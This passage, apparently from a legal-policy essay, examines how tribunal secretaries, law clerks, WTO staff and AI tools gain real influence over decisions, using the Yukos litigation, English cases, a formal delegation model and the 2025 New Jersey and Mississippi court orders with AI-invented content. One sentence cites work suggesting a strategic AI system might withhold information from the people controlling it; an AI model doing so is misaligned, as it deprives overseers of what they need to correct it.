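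The court agreed with Russia that the tribunal should have informed the parties fully about Valasek's role and had failed to do so. But it let the awards stand because the failure was not serious enough to justify annulling them.

### What the Dutch Supreme Court said about the assistant

The Supreme Court said almost nothing. Before ruling, it received an opinion from an advocate general, a legal adviser who recommends how it should decide. That opinion, Vlas (2021), reviewed the literature on tribunal secretaries and found it divided. Gary Born, whose treatise on arbitration is widely used, sees no automatic ban on secretaries drafting as long as the arbitrators review the work carefully. Others think that arbitrators must give their reasons in their own words, or that a secretary should never draft the substantive parts of an award.

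Vlas concluded that drafting by a secretary isn't a breach in itself, because no generally accepted rule forbids it. A challenger has to show something more, for instance that the arbitrators adopted the text blindly or that the secretary had an unacceptable part in the decision-making. Vlas conceded that proving such things is "never easy", but he thought the burden was justified because accusing arbitrators of neglecting their personal duty is very serious and courts should be slow to annul awards.

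Russia objected that the personal duty would mean little if arbitrators could delegate all the drafting and then prove their involvement merely by signing. Vlas partly agreed. He wrote that signatures can show that the right number of arbitrators made the award, but don't by themselves prove that the arbitrators did the work personally. Russia still had to prove that they hadn't.

In November 2021 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2021) rejected the complaints about Valasek without giving reasons. Dutch law allows this when a complaint can't succeed and raises no question that matters for the unity or development of the law. The court's own English summary, *Supreme Court quashes Court of Appeal's Judgement in arbitration case Yukos* (2021), confirms that the Hague ruling on the tribunal's mandate became final. Citing the Supreme Court for a rule that assistants may draft awards would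 be wrong, because the reasoning on that question comes from the Court of Appeal and from Vlas.

The litigation continued for another four years over a different matter, Russia's claim that the shareholders had committed fraud during the arbitration. The Supreme Court held that the Hague judges had wrongly dismissed this claim on procedural grounds and sent it to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal. That court rejected Russia's case in February 2024, as RFE/RL's *Dutch Court Rejects Russia's Appeal Against Order To Pay Over $50 Billion* reports. In October 2025 the Supreme Court dismissed Russia's last appeal and called its decision "a definitive end" to the dispute over the awards, according to AP (2025). The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that Russia had raised the fraud claim too late.

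The shareholders still have to collect the money. London's High Court confirmed in March 2026 that they may enforce the awards, which had grown to more than $65 billion, according to Kommersant's *Английский суд признал решение Гаагского арбитража по делу ЮКОСа* (2026). Russia appealed, and Law360's *Russia Must Put Up Security In $50B Yukos Award Suit* reports that the English Court of Appeal ordered Russia to provide nearly £1 million as security in case it loses and refuses to pay.

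### Two English cases

The English High Court had already dealt with a similar complaint in *Sonatrach v Statoil* (2014), when a party asked it to set aside an award because of the secretary's role. Mr Justice Flaux refused. According to Puertas and Álvarez, he ruled that the party had not established that the secretary took part in the deliberations, and that the court could not infer it.

*P v Q* (2017) went further, with direct evidence that an arbitrator had wanted the secretary's opinion. The tribunal's chairman wrote an email asking the secretary for a reaction to one party's latest letter, but mistakenly sent it to someone on that party's legal team. The party then asked the High Court to remove the other two arbitrators. Tham, in *P v Q and others (No 2) [2017] 1 WLR 3823*, explains that the party accused them of failing to conduct the proceedings properly, since the secretary had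 analysed submissions and drafted procedural orders.

The judge in *P v Q & Ors*, Popplewell (2017), rejected the application. He held that arbitrators must not give up or impair their personal decision-making function, but that asking for a secretary's views on the substance of a dispute doesn't by itself show that they have. This was especially true of this arbitrator, an experienced judge used to hearing junior assistants' suggestions and reaching an independent decision. The law firm Gowling WLG notes that Popplewell compared the secretary to a judge's law clerk. He also took into account that the London Court of International Arbitration, which administered the case, had found no improper delegation.

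These two rulings set slightly different limits. *Sonatrach* depended on whether the secretary had joined in the deliberations, which somebody could at least witness. *P v Q* allowed the secretary to give an opinion on the very point the tribunal had to decide, provided the arbitrator's judgement stayed independent. Because that independence is a fact about the arbitrator's mind, an arbitrator could fail the test without noticing, and it is hard to think of a document that would prove it.

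The comparison with law clerks is also less reassuring than it sounds. Clerks seem to have some effect even on the votes of US Supreme Court justices. Arbitration awards also have much less protection against mistakes than court judgments, which the losing party can usually appeal. The Dutch Supreme Court stressed in the Yukos case that a request for annulment must not become an appeal in disguise, so an error that the secretary makes and the arbitrators miss will often be permanent.

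### Who writes the World Trade Organization's rulings?

The Secretariat of the World Trade Organization is in a stronger position than any tribunal assistant. Under the organisation's rules, it proposes the panellists for each dispute, normally three, and then helps them with the legal, historical and procedural aspects of the case. Many panellists are current or former trade diplomats who do the job alongside other work.

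*Who Guards the "Guardians of the System"?* (2022), by the trade lawyer Joost Pauwelyn and the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc, follows the work of World Trade Organization staff through a typical case. Staff members help to select the panel, write an "issues paper" that analyses the dispute for it, attend its deliberations and draft the ruling. In an earlier working paper, *Who Writes the Rulings of the World Trade Organization?* (2019), Pauwelyn and Pelc used text analysis to investigate who wrote the rulings, and concluded that the staff had more control over the writing of panel reports than the panellists did.

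The Hague court's objection applies here too, since a text analysis can't show whether the panellists told the staff what to write. But Pauwelyn and Pelc, unlike Russia, have evidence of how the staff take part before anyone drafts a ruling, through the issues paper and by being in the room. This makes it more plausible that the staff influence the outcome as well as the wording, though it doesn't show how often a panel would have decided differently without them.

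The Secretariat's role also has a reasonable defence. Governments deliberately gave panels expert help, and permanent staff can keep rulings consistent from one panel to the next in a way that part-time panellists can't. Panels are free to change drafts they dislike, but whether they do may depend on the panellists' position. Arbitrators pick their own assistants, whereas the Secretariat helps to pick the panellists, so a panellist who hopes to serve again has some reason not to challenge its drafts.

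Governments that suspect WTO staff, rather than the panelists, of deciding a case have no obvious place to complain. Panel deliberations are confidential, and no outside court can annul a ruling. Appeals cover only questions of law and go to the WTO's Appellate Body, which in December 2019 lost the quorum it needs to hear new cases.

### Does a responsible signer cure delegation?

The Dutch and English judges both said, in effect, that it doesn't matter where a draft came from if the person who signs it has checked it and stands behind it. This is a serious argument, because decision-makers take ideas from the parties' lawyers, from textbooks and from each other, and nobody thinks they have delegated the decision. An arbitrator who goes through a draft chapter, tests it against the evidence and agrees with it has decided the case just as much as one who wrote every word.

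Delegating work to an assistant is also cheaper. According to Živković's summary, the Yukos arbitrators charged €750–850 an hour and Valasek charged €250–325. If an arbitrator had done Valasek's 2,625 hours of work, the parties would have paid at least €1.1 million more. That hardly matters in a $50 billion case, but the ratio between the rates is the same in smaller disputes.

In this argument, arbitrators may delegate the drafting if they check the draft, and their signature is only a sign that they did. An Italian case, *Sacheri v Robotto* (1989), shows why a signature isn't enough without that check. Arbitrators with no legal training hired a lawyer to write their award. Živković reports that Italy's Supreme Court found this improper because the arbitrators were unable to reach the legal decision themselves and "could not critically examine" the draft. They had presumably read it and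 agreed with it, but that wasn't enough because they couldn't have told if it was wrong.

The Yukos arbitrators were eminent lawyers, so *Sacheri* would not have helped Russia much. But its reasoning extends beyond non-lawyers. A specialist who gets a 200-page draft two days before the deadline, or who doesn't know that a chatbot did part of the research, may also be unable to examine the draft critically.

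*The Fourth Man* quotes an expert opinion that the Columbia law professor George Bermann gave for the American enforcement proceedings. Bermann said that a secretary generally may not produce even a first draft of the substantive parts of an award, however carefully the tribunal reviews it afterwards. He cited a 2015 survey by Queen Mary University of London, based on 763 questionnaires and 105 interviews, in which over 87% of respondents opposed letting secretaries draft those parts or discuss the merits with the arbitrators.

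That figure is hard to reconcile with Vlas's finding that no generally accepted rule exists. *The Fourth Man* questions whether the respondents were entirely candid, so the survey may be better evidence of what arbitrators think they ought to do than of what they do. Even so, it suggests that a party who hears the word "assistant" won't expect that person to draft the chapter on liability.

Drafting is also hard to separate from deciding because whoever drafts a chapter on liability has to choose which testimony to rely on, which arguments deserve ten pages and which can go in a footnote. The arbitrators can reverse any of these small decisions, but only if they notice that there was a choice. The Spanish Arbitration Club tried to deal with this in a 2019 code under which, as Puertas and Álvarez describe it, the secretary should not evaluate the parties' positions on the facts or the law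 at all. This rule seems to address people's concern more closely, although it would be no easier to police.

### Proof that challengers can hardly get

If an assistant had decided part of the Yukos case, it is difficult to see how Russia could have proved it. The linguists' evidence concerned only authorship. The assistant's hours could have had an innocent explanation, and the tribunal treated the breakdown of those hours, which might have ruled that explanation out, as part of its confidential deliberations. Puertas and Álvarez, who think the Court of Appeal's decision was sound, acknowledge that some will see it as demanding evidence that "can hardly be obtained".

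Russia also offered to question Valasek as a witness. According to Vlas, the offer covered both the hours and Valasek's contributions to the tribunal's decision-making. The Court of Appeal rejected the offer as irrelevant because it already assumed that Valasek had drafted the chapters. It then ruled against Russia for failing to prove that he had taken part in the decision-making, one of the subjects Russia had wanted to ask him about. Vlas defended the refusal by saying that appeal judges have discretion in how they read the documents before them. That may be right under Dutch procedure, but it doesn't address the complaint that the court ruled against Russia for lack of proof after declining to hear the witness most likely to have it.

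English law is no more helpful to challengers. Wolters Kluwer's *P v Q* explains that the party in that case asked for the documents that had passed between the tribunal and its secretary. In a companion ruling, the court refused, saying that arbitrators would have to hand over documents only "in the very rarest of cases, if ever" (quoted in Bird & Bird's *English court rules on the role of tribunal secretaries*).

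Judges have good reasons for this caution. A party that has just lost $50 billion will challenge anything it can, and if high hours were enough to make the assistant testify, losing parties would routinely ask for it. Arbitration is supposed to end disputes, and the Yukos litigation took more than a decade even without an inquiry into the deliberations. But this caution also means that successful challenges depend largely on luck. In *Sacheri* the arbitrators had openly said they couldn't decide the legal issues. In *P v Q* the party learned what the chairman was asking the secretary only because an email was misdirected, and its challenge still failed.

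As a more modest remedy, Puertas and Álvarez suggest that tribunals or arbitral institutions give the parties a general description of what the secretary does. They see no compelling reason why the secrecy of deliberations should prevent this. They seem to be right, since a statement such as "The assistant will prepare first drafts of the chapters on liability and damages" doesn't reveal which way anyone is leaning. A party that learns this at the start can object or ask for a different arrangement before drafting begins. Russia had to infer it from the fees, when the only remedy left was to throw out an arbitration that had taken almost ten years.

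## How can an assistant with no authority determine a decision?

An assistant can't vote or sign, so any influence has to pass through a decision-maker who is free to reject it. The four main routes are choosing what reaches the decision-maker, summarising it, writing the first draft, and knowing the file better than the person who signs. The clerk in the late-delivery example could use all four in an afternoon, even with a diligent judge.

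### Choosing and summarising what the decision-maker reads

In that example, the judge can reject all five cases but can't weigh the missing sixth. Doctors have the same difficulty with medical notes drafted by AI. *For the record*, a review of research on such notes, explains that omissions may be especially hard to spot because the reader has to notice what is absent. Opposing lawyers partly solve this problem in court, since each has a reason to cite the case that the other left out, but nobody does this for a memo that stays inside chambers.

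The same applies if software does the choosing. According to *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), an AI system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority "even if managers retain formal sign-off".

Some of the best evidence on selection comes from government. In *How bureaucrats shape political decisions*, Blom-Hansen, Baekgaard and Serritzlew (2021) studied politicians and officials in five political systems. They reasoned that officials can influence politicians through information only if officials are willing to use it that way, politicians rely on it, and its presentation affects what politicians want. They found evidence of all three. Because few officials would openly admit to being willing to use information this way, the researchers gave some of them a list of harmless statements and others the same list plus a sensitive one. Each official reported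 only how many statements they agreed with. The difference between the two groups' averages shows what share agreed with the sensitive statement, without revealing any individual's answer.

A summary can influence a reader even if it leaves out nothing important, because it changes how much weight each point gets. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results on disputed health questions, some with an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms. Readers' attitudes moved towards the summary's position by about a quarter of a standard deviation, roughly enough to move someone from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile. Summaries that stressed benefits had more effect on people who knew less about the topic. A judge new to an area of law is arguably in a similar position, although reading a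 memo for work is a different task from glancing at search results.

An AI summary can also change the tone of its source, and a reader who sees only the summary would have no way to notice. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) found a change of sentiment in about 22% of cases, mostly to or from neutral and rarely an outright reversal. The models are now outdated, so the figure is weak evidence about current tools.

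### Writing the first draft

Anchoring is the pull of a starting value on a later judgement. In a typical experiment, people compare a quantity with an arbitrary number and then estimate the quantity, and their estimates stay too close to the number. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combined 2,601 results and found a large average effect, about 0.8 standard deviations, which stayed large after correcting for publication bias. The effect was smaller or absent when people merely happened to see a number beforehand. In a meta-analysis of legal decisions, Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues concluded that the strength of anchoring may depend on several factors.

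A clerk who puts $40,000 into a draft damages award has probably influenced the final figure, even if the judge changes it. But most of a draft is prose, and experiments with numbers can't show how much a paragraph influences its reader.

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs giving their political opinions, then gave them AI versions to edit until the text reflected what they thought. People edited the AI text only 23% of the time, and mostly lightly. Readers who didn't know which version was which thought the writers sounded more confident and more extreme in the AI paragraphs than in their own. Most writers said they didn't want to seem more extreme, yet they preferred the AI version in 63% of cases. In a follow-up study, warning people about these distortions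 made no reliable difference.

These writers had an advantage over a judge with a clerk's draft, because they had just worked out their own view on paper. But a judge has more at stake and may edit more carefully. The most useful result for courts is that giving the AI model the writer's bullet points hardly reduced how much its text shifted readers' impressions. The average shift on 100-point scales was 10.5 points when the model had only a numerical rating of the writer's opinion, 10.2 when it had the bullet points, and 4.8 when it rewrote the writer's full paragraph. A judge who gives a clerk a short outline may therefore have less control over the opinion than it seems, at least if the clerk gives the outline to a chatbot.

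Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, help explain why people don't notice an assistant's influence. They interviewed 19 people who had just written with a deliberately opinionated AI assistant, and analysed logs from 1,291 writing sessions. The assistant offered text whenever the writer paused. Writers spent much of their time judging its suggestions instead of thinking of their own points, and topics it raised tended to appear even in passages they wrote themselves. They still felt in full control because they could always edit the text. In two experiments with 2,582 people, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* found that writers' attitudes also shifted towards the position of a biased assistant. A clerk who drafts with such a tool could therefore sincerely recommend its view to the judge.

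Drafts seem to influence people much less when they know the matter at first hand. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, 100 clinicians sent 919 replies over 16 weeks. They started from the AI draft in 58% of cases, and only 43% of those replies kept more than a tenth of its wording, so about three-quarters of all replies used little or none of the draft's text. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* also found substantial changes, including corrections to names and medication doses. Expertise may help as well. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), authors generally edited AI-written abstracts less than human-written ones, but those with doctorates edited the AI abstracts substantially more.

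Judges don't simply follow AI output, either. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviewed research on AI decision aids in court and concluded that they have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. But these aids mostly give the judge a risk assessment to consider alongside the rest of the case, whereas a draft order already contains a result and the reasons for it.

### Knowing the file better than the signer

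The last route is to tell the decision-maker that an option is not feasible, which requires no document. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy preferred a limited air strike on the Soviet missiles. As Blom-Hansen and colleagues retell the story, the Air Force told him that a strike would have to be massive, so he chose a naval blockade. Civilian experts later found that a limited strike had been realistic. The Air Force had no authority to make the choice, but its answer removed the option Kennedy wanted, and he had no quick way to check it.

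An assistant who has spent three weeks with a file can determine the decision of a judge who has an hour. The judge can overrule the assistant at any time, but would need to know something the assistant doesn't, or at least enough to see that the assistant is wrong.

### A model of real authority

The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) built a simple model of this idea in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. A superior (here, the decision-maker) and a subordinate (the assistant) look into a decision, and neither knows at first which option is good. The superior finds out with probability *E*, which rises with effort, and the assistant finds out with probability *e*.

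An informed decision-maker picks the best option and can ignore the assistant. An uninformed one adopts the assistant's proposal, because choosing blindly could turn out worse. If neither is informed, nothing happens. The assistant therefore determines the outcome when it is informed and the decision-maker is not. If the decision-maker is informed with probability *E* and the assistant with probability *e*, this happens with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, which is the assistant's real authority.

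To see how much effort the decision-maker should make, suppose that a good outcome is worth 1 to the decision-maker and effort costs *E*²/2, so each extra bit of checking costs more than the last. The assistant's preferred option suits the decision-maker with probability *a*, and is otherwise worth nothing. The decision-maker's expected payoff is then

*E* + (1 − *E*)*ea* − *E*²/2.

A decision-maker who relies on the assistant expects a benefit of *ae*, and becoming informed raises this to 1. The gain from a little more effort is therefore proportional to 1 − *ae*, while the added burden is proportional to *E*. The best level of effort is *E* = 1 − *ae*, where the two are equal.

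The table sets *a* at 0.8 and compares an assistant informed half the time with one informed 90% of the time.

| | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker's best effort, *E* | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Assistant's real authority, (1 − *E*)*e* | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Chance that the outcome suits the decision-maker | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Cost of the decision-maker's effort | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Decision-maker's payoff | 0.58 | 0.76 |

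The better-informed assistant gets more than three times as much real authority, because it knows more and the decision-maker checks less. Each change multiplies the assistant's real authority by 1.8. Checking less is sensible if the assistant is nearly always informed and usually wants what the decision-maker wants, because the decision-maker's own research will then seldom change the decision.

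But the outcome hardly improves. If the decision-maker had kept effort at 0.60, the better assistant would have raised the chance of a suitable outcome from 0.76 to 0.89. Because the decision-maker puts in less effort, the chance rises only to 0.80, and nearly four-fifths of the gain in payoff comes from saved effort. That saving mostly benefits the decision-maker, though the parties to a case may get a shorter wait.

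A heavier workload has a similar effect. If checking were twice as hard for the decision-maker in the first column, the best effort would fall from 0.60 to 0.30 and the assistant's real authority would rise from 0.20 to 0.35. Aghion and Tirole see an advantage in this because assistants have more reason to do good research if their superior is unlikely to overrule them. In their model, a firm even does best to leave its managers somewhat overloaded, since an overloaded manager can credibly promise not to interfere.

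In the model, an assistant can also have a reason to keep quiet. An assistant can often make the superior's own investigation easier, for instance by pointing to the three documents that matter. Aghion and Tirole show that the assistant gains from doing so only if the probability that the superior's preferred option also suits the assistant is higher than *e*. If that probability is 0.8, an assistant with *e* = 0.5 benefits from helping, but one with *e* = 0.9 does better by not helping. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) used the model to suggest that a strategic AI system might face a similar choice about what to share with the people controlling it.

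Real people don't follow the model exactly. In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) had people play a delegation game in a laboratory. Many kept authority when giving it up would have paid better. Those in control put in too much effort, and many subordinates put in too little. This suggests that some decision-makers will check more than the table implies, although the people in the laboratory didn't face a backlog of several hundred cases.

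### When this kind of delegation works well

A decision-maker does well to rely on an informed assistant when the two want the same thing, the stakes are modest and the decision-maker's time is scarce. The assistant's real authority depends heavily on trust. If *a* were 0.3 instead of 0.8, a decision-maker with the better-informed assistant would choose an effort of 0.73, and the assistant's real authority would fall from 0.65 to 0.24. Supreme Court justices do something similar when they discount pool memos from ideologically distant offices.

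The basic model leaves out several things that matter in chambers, including deadlines and reputation. Aghion and Tirole add deadlines later in the paper, where superiors become more likely to rubber-stamp a decision as it becomes more urgent. They also discuss how a superior with many subordinates may become known for stepping in only on important matters, which encourages the subordinates to work.

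The paper discusses selecting loyal staff only in a footnote, which mentions recruitment and training as ways to bring a subordinate's aims closer to the superior's. Judges do this when they hire like-minded clerks. When their aims match fully (*a* = 1) and *e* = 0.9, the decision-maker's optimal effort is only 0.10 and the assistant's real authority is 0.81, so the most loyal assistant has the most control. This is harmless in the model because an informed assistant is never mistaken, but in practice a loyal clerk can misread a statute.

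Other assumptions fit courts badly too. One is that the decision-maker knows how well informed the assistant is likely to be and how far their aims agree. Another is that the decision-maker can leave things as they are if nobody learns anything, whereas a judge usually has to rule for one side. A third is that an assistant who has learned nothing prefers to say so. Chatbots make this last assumption much weaker, because an intern who doesn't understand the question can use one to produce a confident half-page.

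### Adding an AI tool to the chain

The following extension is an illustration and isn't part of Aghion and Tirole's model. Suppose the operator always has an answer from an AI tool and, with probability *d*, understands the matter well enough without the tool to replace a bad answer. The tool's output then determines the decision whenever neither the decision-maker nor the operator understands the matter. If whether one understands is independent of whether the other does, this happens with probability (1 − *E*)(1 − *d*).

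The decision-maker in the second column expects a well-informed assistant and chooses *E* = 0.28. If the operator does understand 90% of matters, the tool settles about 7% of all matters. If the operator has come to rely on the tool and *d* has dropped to 0.3, the tool settles about 50%. The decision-maker's effort stays the same because the memos look as good as before.

Such a drop is plausible. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans analysed a manager who can give a decision either to a person or to an AI system. If the manager wants the person to keep learning about the decision, the manager may reasonably invest less in making the AI reliable. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the danger that people "fall asleep at the wheel" when the AI frequently decides. An operator still has to check, so the case isn't identical,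 but the temptation to stop paying attention is much the same.

The 50% figure could easily be too low. A file that confuses the operator will often also confuse the judge, so the two probabilities are unlikely to be independent. If the operator's and judge's failures overlapped as much as possible, the tool would settle 70% of matters. A good tool may still settle most of these correctly.

The tool's reliability also affects how much internal disclosure would help. Suppose the operator admits to understanding only 30% of matters. A decision-maker who thinks the tool's unchecked answers are worthless should raise *E* to 0.76, which cuts the share of matters the tool settles from 50% to about 17%. One who thinks those answers are suitable 60% of the time should raise *E* only to 0.34, and the tool would still settle about 46%.

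## What happens when court staff use AI for a judge?

Nobody has measured how often an AI tool settles a matter in a real judge's chambers, but a December 2025 survey gives some idea of how many chambers use one. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) listed 1,738 US federal judges. The list covered bankruptcy judges, magistrate judges (who handle much of the preliminary work in trial courts), district judges and appeals judges, but not the Supreme Court. They emailed a short questionnaire to a random sample of about 29% of each type. Of the 502 judges who received it, 112 answered.

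About 62% of them had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22% did so weekly or daily. They preferred tools made for lawyers. About 38% had used the AI features of Westlaw, a legal research service, while 29% had used ChatGPT.

Legal research was the most common purpose, with 30.0% of judges saying they used AI for it themselves and 39.8% saying other people in their chambers did. The figures for reviewing documents were closer, at 15.5% and 16.7%. Only 1.8% of judges said they used AI to draft orders, opinions or other documents for a case.

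With 108 answers to the question about staff, the 39.8% figure could be off by about nine points in either direction by chance alone. Judges with strong views about AI may also have been more or less willing than others to respond. Only six appeals judges responded, so the survey is very weak evidence about their courts.

### What judges know about their staff's use

The figures for staff are weaker evidence than those for judges, because the researchers asked judges about their staff rather than asking the staff. Jaitley and colleagues expect some under-reporting, since a judge can easily miss a clerk's use of a chatbot but is unlikely to imagine it. The question also had no "don't know" option, so judges who didn't know had to guess or tick "other" and explain, as at least two did. Some of the 45% of judges who reported that nobody else in their chambers used AI may only have meant that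 they hadn't heard of anyone using it.

Some judges also gave inconsistent answers about their own AI use. Fifteen answered "I don't use AI in my work" two questions after reporting that they used one of the listed tools, and three of those fifteen had reported using it weekly. If judges can overlook their own weekly use, they can presumably overlook a clerk's. Another judge reported using no AI tools but receiving research from a spouse who did, an arrangement that a chambers policy would probably not cover.

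One judge described a clerk who wrote a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. Ten of the 11 cases in the AI memo didn't exist. The judge didn't know which tool it was. The clerk was well placed to notice because she had already done the research. Several other judges said their staff use AI as a starting point instead, sometimes for subjects they know little about. Staff are least able to recognise a bad answer on those subjects, though starting with AI may still be sensible.

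A third of the judges (33.3%) permitted their staff to use AI, 20.4% formally prohibited it and 24.1% had no official policy. Many added comments, and the table pairs each policy with a comment from one judge who chose it.

| Policy for staff | Share of judges | One judge's comment, in paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted and encouraged | 7.4% | AI may not generate the content of orders or opinions |
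| Permitted | 25.9% | Staff must independently verify everything AI produces |
| Discouraged but not formally prohibited | 17.6% | Clerks sometimes use it for deeper legal research |
| Formally prohibited | 20.4% | Clerks may use Westlaw's AI for legal research |
| No official policy | 24.1% | Staff may not use AI to draft court documents |

The remaining judges had no staff in their chambers. The policy labels are a poor guide to what staff may do, since a clerk can use AI for research under a judge who formally prohibits it, yet be barred from drafting with it under a judge who has no policy. Formal bans were rarer among bankruptcy judges (7%) than among district and magistrate judges (about 26%). Only 39% of all the judges recalled the court administration offering AI training.

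Most of the comments concern what staff may use AI for and how they must check the results. One judge mentioned that staff had to disclose their use and get permission, and another required special permission. Other judges may well expect their clerks to tell them when they use AI, even without a written rule, but an unwritten expectation like that failed in New Jersey.

### The intern in New Jersey

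In July 2025 Julien Neals, a federal district judge in New Jersey, withdrew an opinion in a lawsuit by investors in the drug company CorMedix. The opinion misstated the outcomes of earlier cases and contained fake quotations from them, according to the ABA Journal's *After second federal judge withdraws error-riddled ruling, litigants seek explanation*. In October Senator Charles Grassley, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked Neals whether AI had been used in preparing it.

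Neals (2025) replied in a letter to the director of the federal courts' administrative office that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research on the case, without permission and without telling anyone. Neals's chambers already prohibited generative AI for researching or drafting opinions, but the judge had told staff about the ban only orally. The intern's law school also had a strict policy against it. Neither ban prevented the research or brought it to the judge's attention.

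Draft opinions in these chambers normally go through several rounds of review, including a software citation check that clerks verify. According to Neals, this opinion was an early draft that skipped all of this review and reached the docket, the court's official record of filings in a case, by mistake. The opinion, which contained invented quotations, appeared on 30 June. Defence lawyers pointed out the errors on 22 July, and Neals withdrew it the next day.

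Neals then put the ban in writing for all clerks and interns, pending permanent rules from the administrative office. The office had issued only interim guidance. Neals also strengthened the review process and took unspecified action over the intern's conduct.

A written ban is an improvement over a spoken one, because an intern can't claim to have missed or misunderstood a conversation. But Neals's letter doesn't describe any new duty for staff to tell the judge when they use AI, and a ban may make them less likely to do so, because they would be admitting to misconduct. One judge in the survey had made citing an invented case grounds for dismissal. That should make clerks check their citations carefully, but it also gives a clerk who discovers an invented case too late a strong reason to keep quiet.

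The ban's limits are also unclear. Neals distinguished drafting with generative AI from using ordinary research tools with AI built in, which staff can't avoid. That distinction is reasonable for a search engine that ranks cases, but it is less clear for a research service that answers a typed question in four paragraphs, which is roughly what the intern wanted from ChatGPT.

In a footnote to the final CorMedix opinion, the court acknowledged that it had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion" and withdrawn it. As Neals quotes it, the footnote doesn't mention AI. Someone who read only the opinion would probably conclude that a staff member had uploaded the wrong file, which is true on Neals's account but leaves out where the quotations came from.

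### The clerk in Mississippi

On 20 July 2025, three weeks after the CorMedix opinion appeared, Judge Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, blocked a state law with an order that had stranger errors. The law, House Bill 1193, restricts diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and universities, and teachers, students, parents and organisations had sued over it. Wingate granted a temporary restraining order, which suspends a law briefly while the judge considers whether to block it for longer.

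The order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been part of the case. It claimed without evidence that three universities or colleges had already cancelled programmes because of the law, and it attributed to the law four phrases that aren't in it, including "critical race theory". It also relied on written declarations from four people who, the appeals court later said, "may not even exist". *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) lists these errors from the appeals court's opinion. *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026) reports that the supposed plaintiffs included the Mississippi Library Association and a student union.

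People who saw the order suspected AI but couldn't be sure. Christina Frohock, a law professor who studies the dangers of AI for the legal system, was reluctant to blame it when States Newsroom, a network of American news sites, reported on the order. She was also puzzled that a court could misstate basic facts from its own case file.

Wingate (2025) answered Grassley's questions in October. A law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant" to gather public information from the docket. As in New Jersey, the order was supposedly an early draft that had reached the docket without the usual review. Wingate called the root cause "a lapse in human oversight". Unlike Neals, he did not mention any rule about staff using AI, or say whether the clerk had permission or whether anyone else in chambers knew.

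This account is hard to reconcile with the errors. A tool that was only summarising the docket should have got the plaintiffs right, since their names are in the complaint that opened the case. Perhaps Perplexity couldn't open the court's documents and took the missing information from elsewhere, or perhaps the clerk asked it for more than a summary. The clerk's questions and Perplexity's answers would probably show what happened, but Wingate's letter includes neither.

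The two judges' letters, dated a day apart, share several nearly identical sentences, including the ones about the early draft and a footnote about the citation software, so they aren't fully independent evidence. The judges may have consulted each other or had help from the same adviser, and the explanation may still be true in both cases. The Washington Times (2025) reported that both judges signed the final rulings, but neither letter makes clear whether the judge had read the faulty draft before it went out.

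Wingate's remedies were more specific than Neals's. A second law clerk must now review every draft independently before the judge gets it, and staff must print each cited case from Westlaw and attach it to the final draft. The printing rule should catch any invented case, because there would be nothing to print. It wouldn't catch the false plaintiffs, the missing declarations or the invented phrases from the law, which made up most of the errors in this order. Catching those depends on the second clerk comparing the draft with the case file and the text of the law.

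### What happened to the faulty order

Mississippi's lawyers reported the errors on 22 July. The next day the court took the order off the public docket and replaced it with a corrected version, also dated 20 July. The law firm Ropes & Gray quotes a notice to the lawyers in which the court acknowledged "clerical errors referencing improper parties and factual allegations".

The corrected order still contained a false citation, to a 1974 appeals court decision called *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*. Reporters at the news site Mississippi Today looked for the case that July and couldn't find it. The case isn't among the state's complaints as the ABA Journal summarised them, so chambers may have fixed only what the state had pointed out. If so, chambers corrected the order without rechecking its citations, although everyone there knew by then that it contained inventions.

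The state asked the court to put the original order back on the docket and explain the errors. It argued, in court papers quoted by States Newsroom, that the appeals court would need a complete record. The ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties* reports that Wingate refused on 1 August and gave no explanation beyond "clerical errors". He held that the court had no obligation to "preserve superseded orders containing clerical errors once corrected".

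In the October letter, Wingate described the same events as an example of openness. He wrote that the law clerk and the court's clerk had "maintained transparency and the chronology of the docket" by recording that one order had replaced another. He said he had hidden the original so that nobody, including people without lawyers, would cite it by mistake. The clerk's office had kept a copy, and another was attached to a motion in the case.

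The appeals court disagreed. It said Wingate had replaced the order without explanation, backdated the new one and removed the old one from public access. The judges were "grateful" and "lucky" that the state had filed a copy.

The two accounts agree on most of the facts. The docket recorded that the order had been replaced, but not what had been wrong with it or why. The copy that Wingate cited as part of the preserved record is the same one the appeals judges felt lucky to have. His letter gives its docket number as 58, which Ropes & Gray identifies as the state's motion to restore the original. The public could therefore still read the faulty order only because the state had attached it to that motion, which Wingate then denied.

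Wingate reasonably worried that people would cite a bad order, but the state had asked the court to restore it marked as superseded, which would have warned readers just as well. Deleting it made the error harder to study and gave the parties less to ask about.

### Did the invented facts affect the decision?

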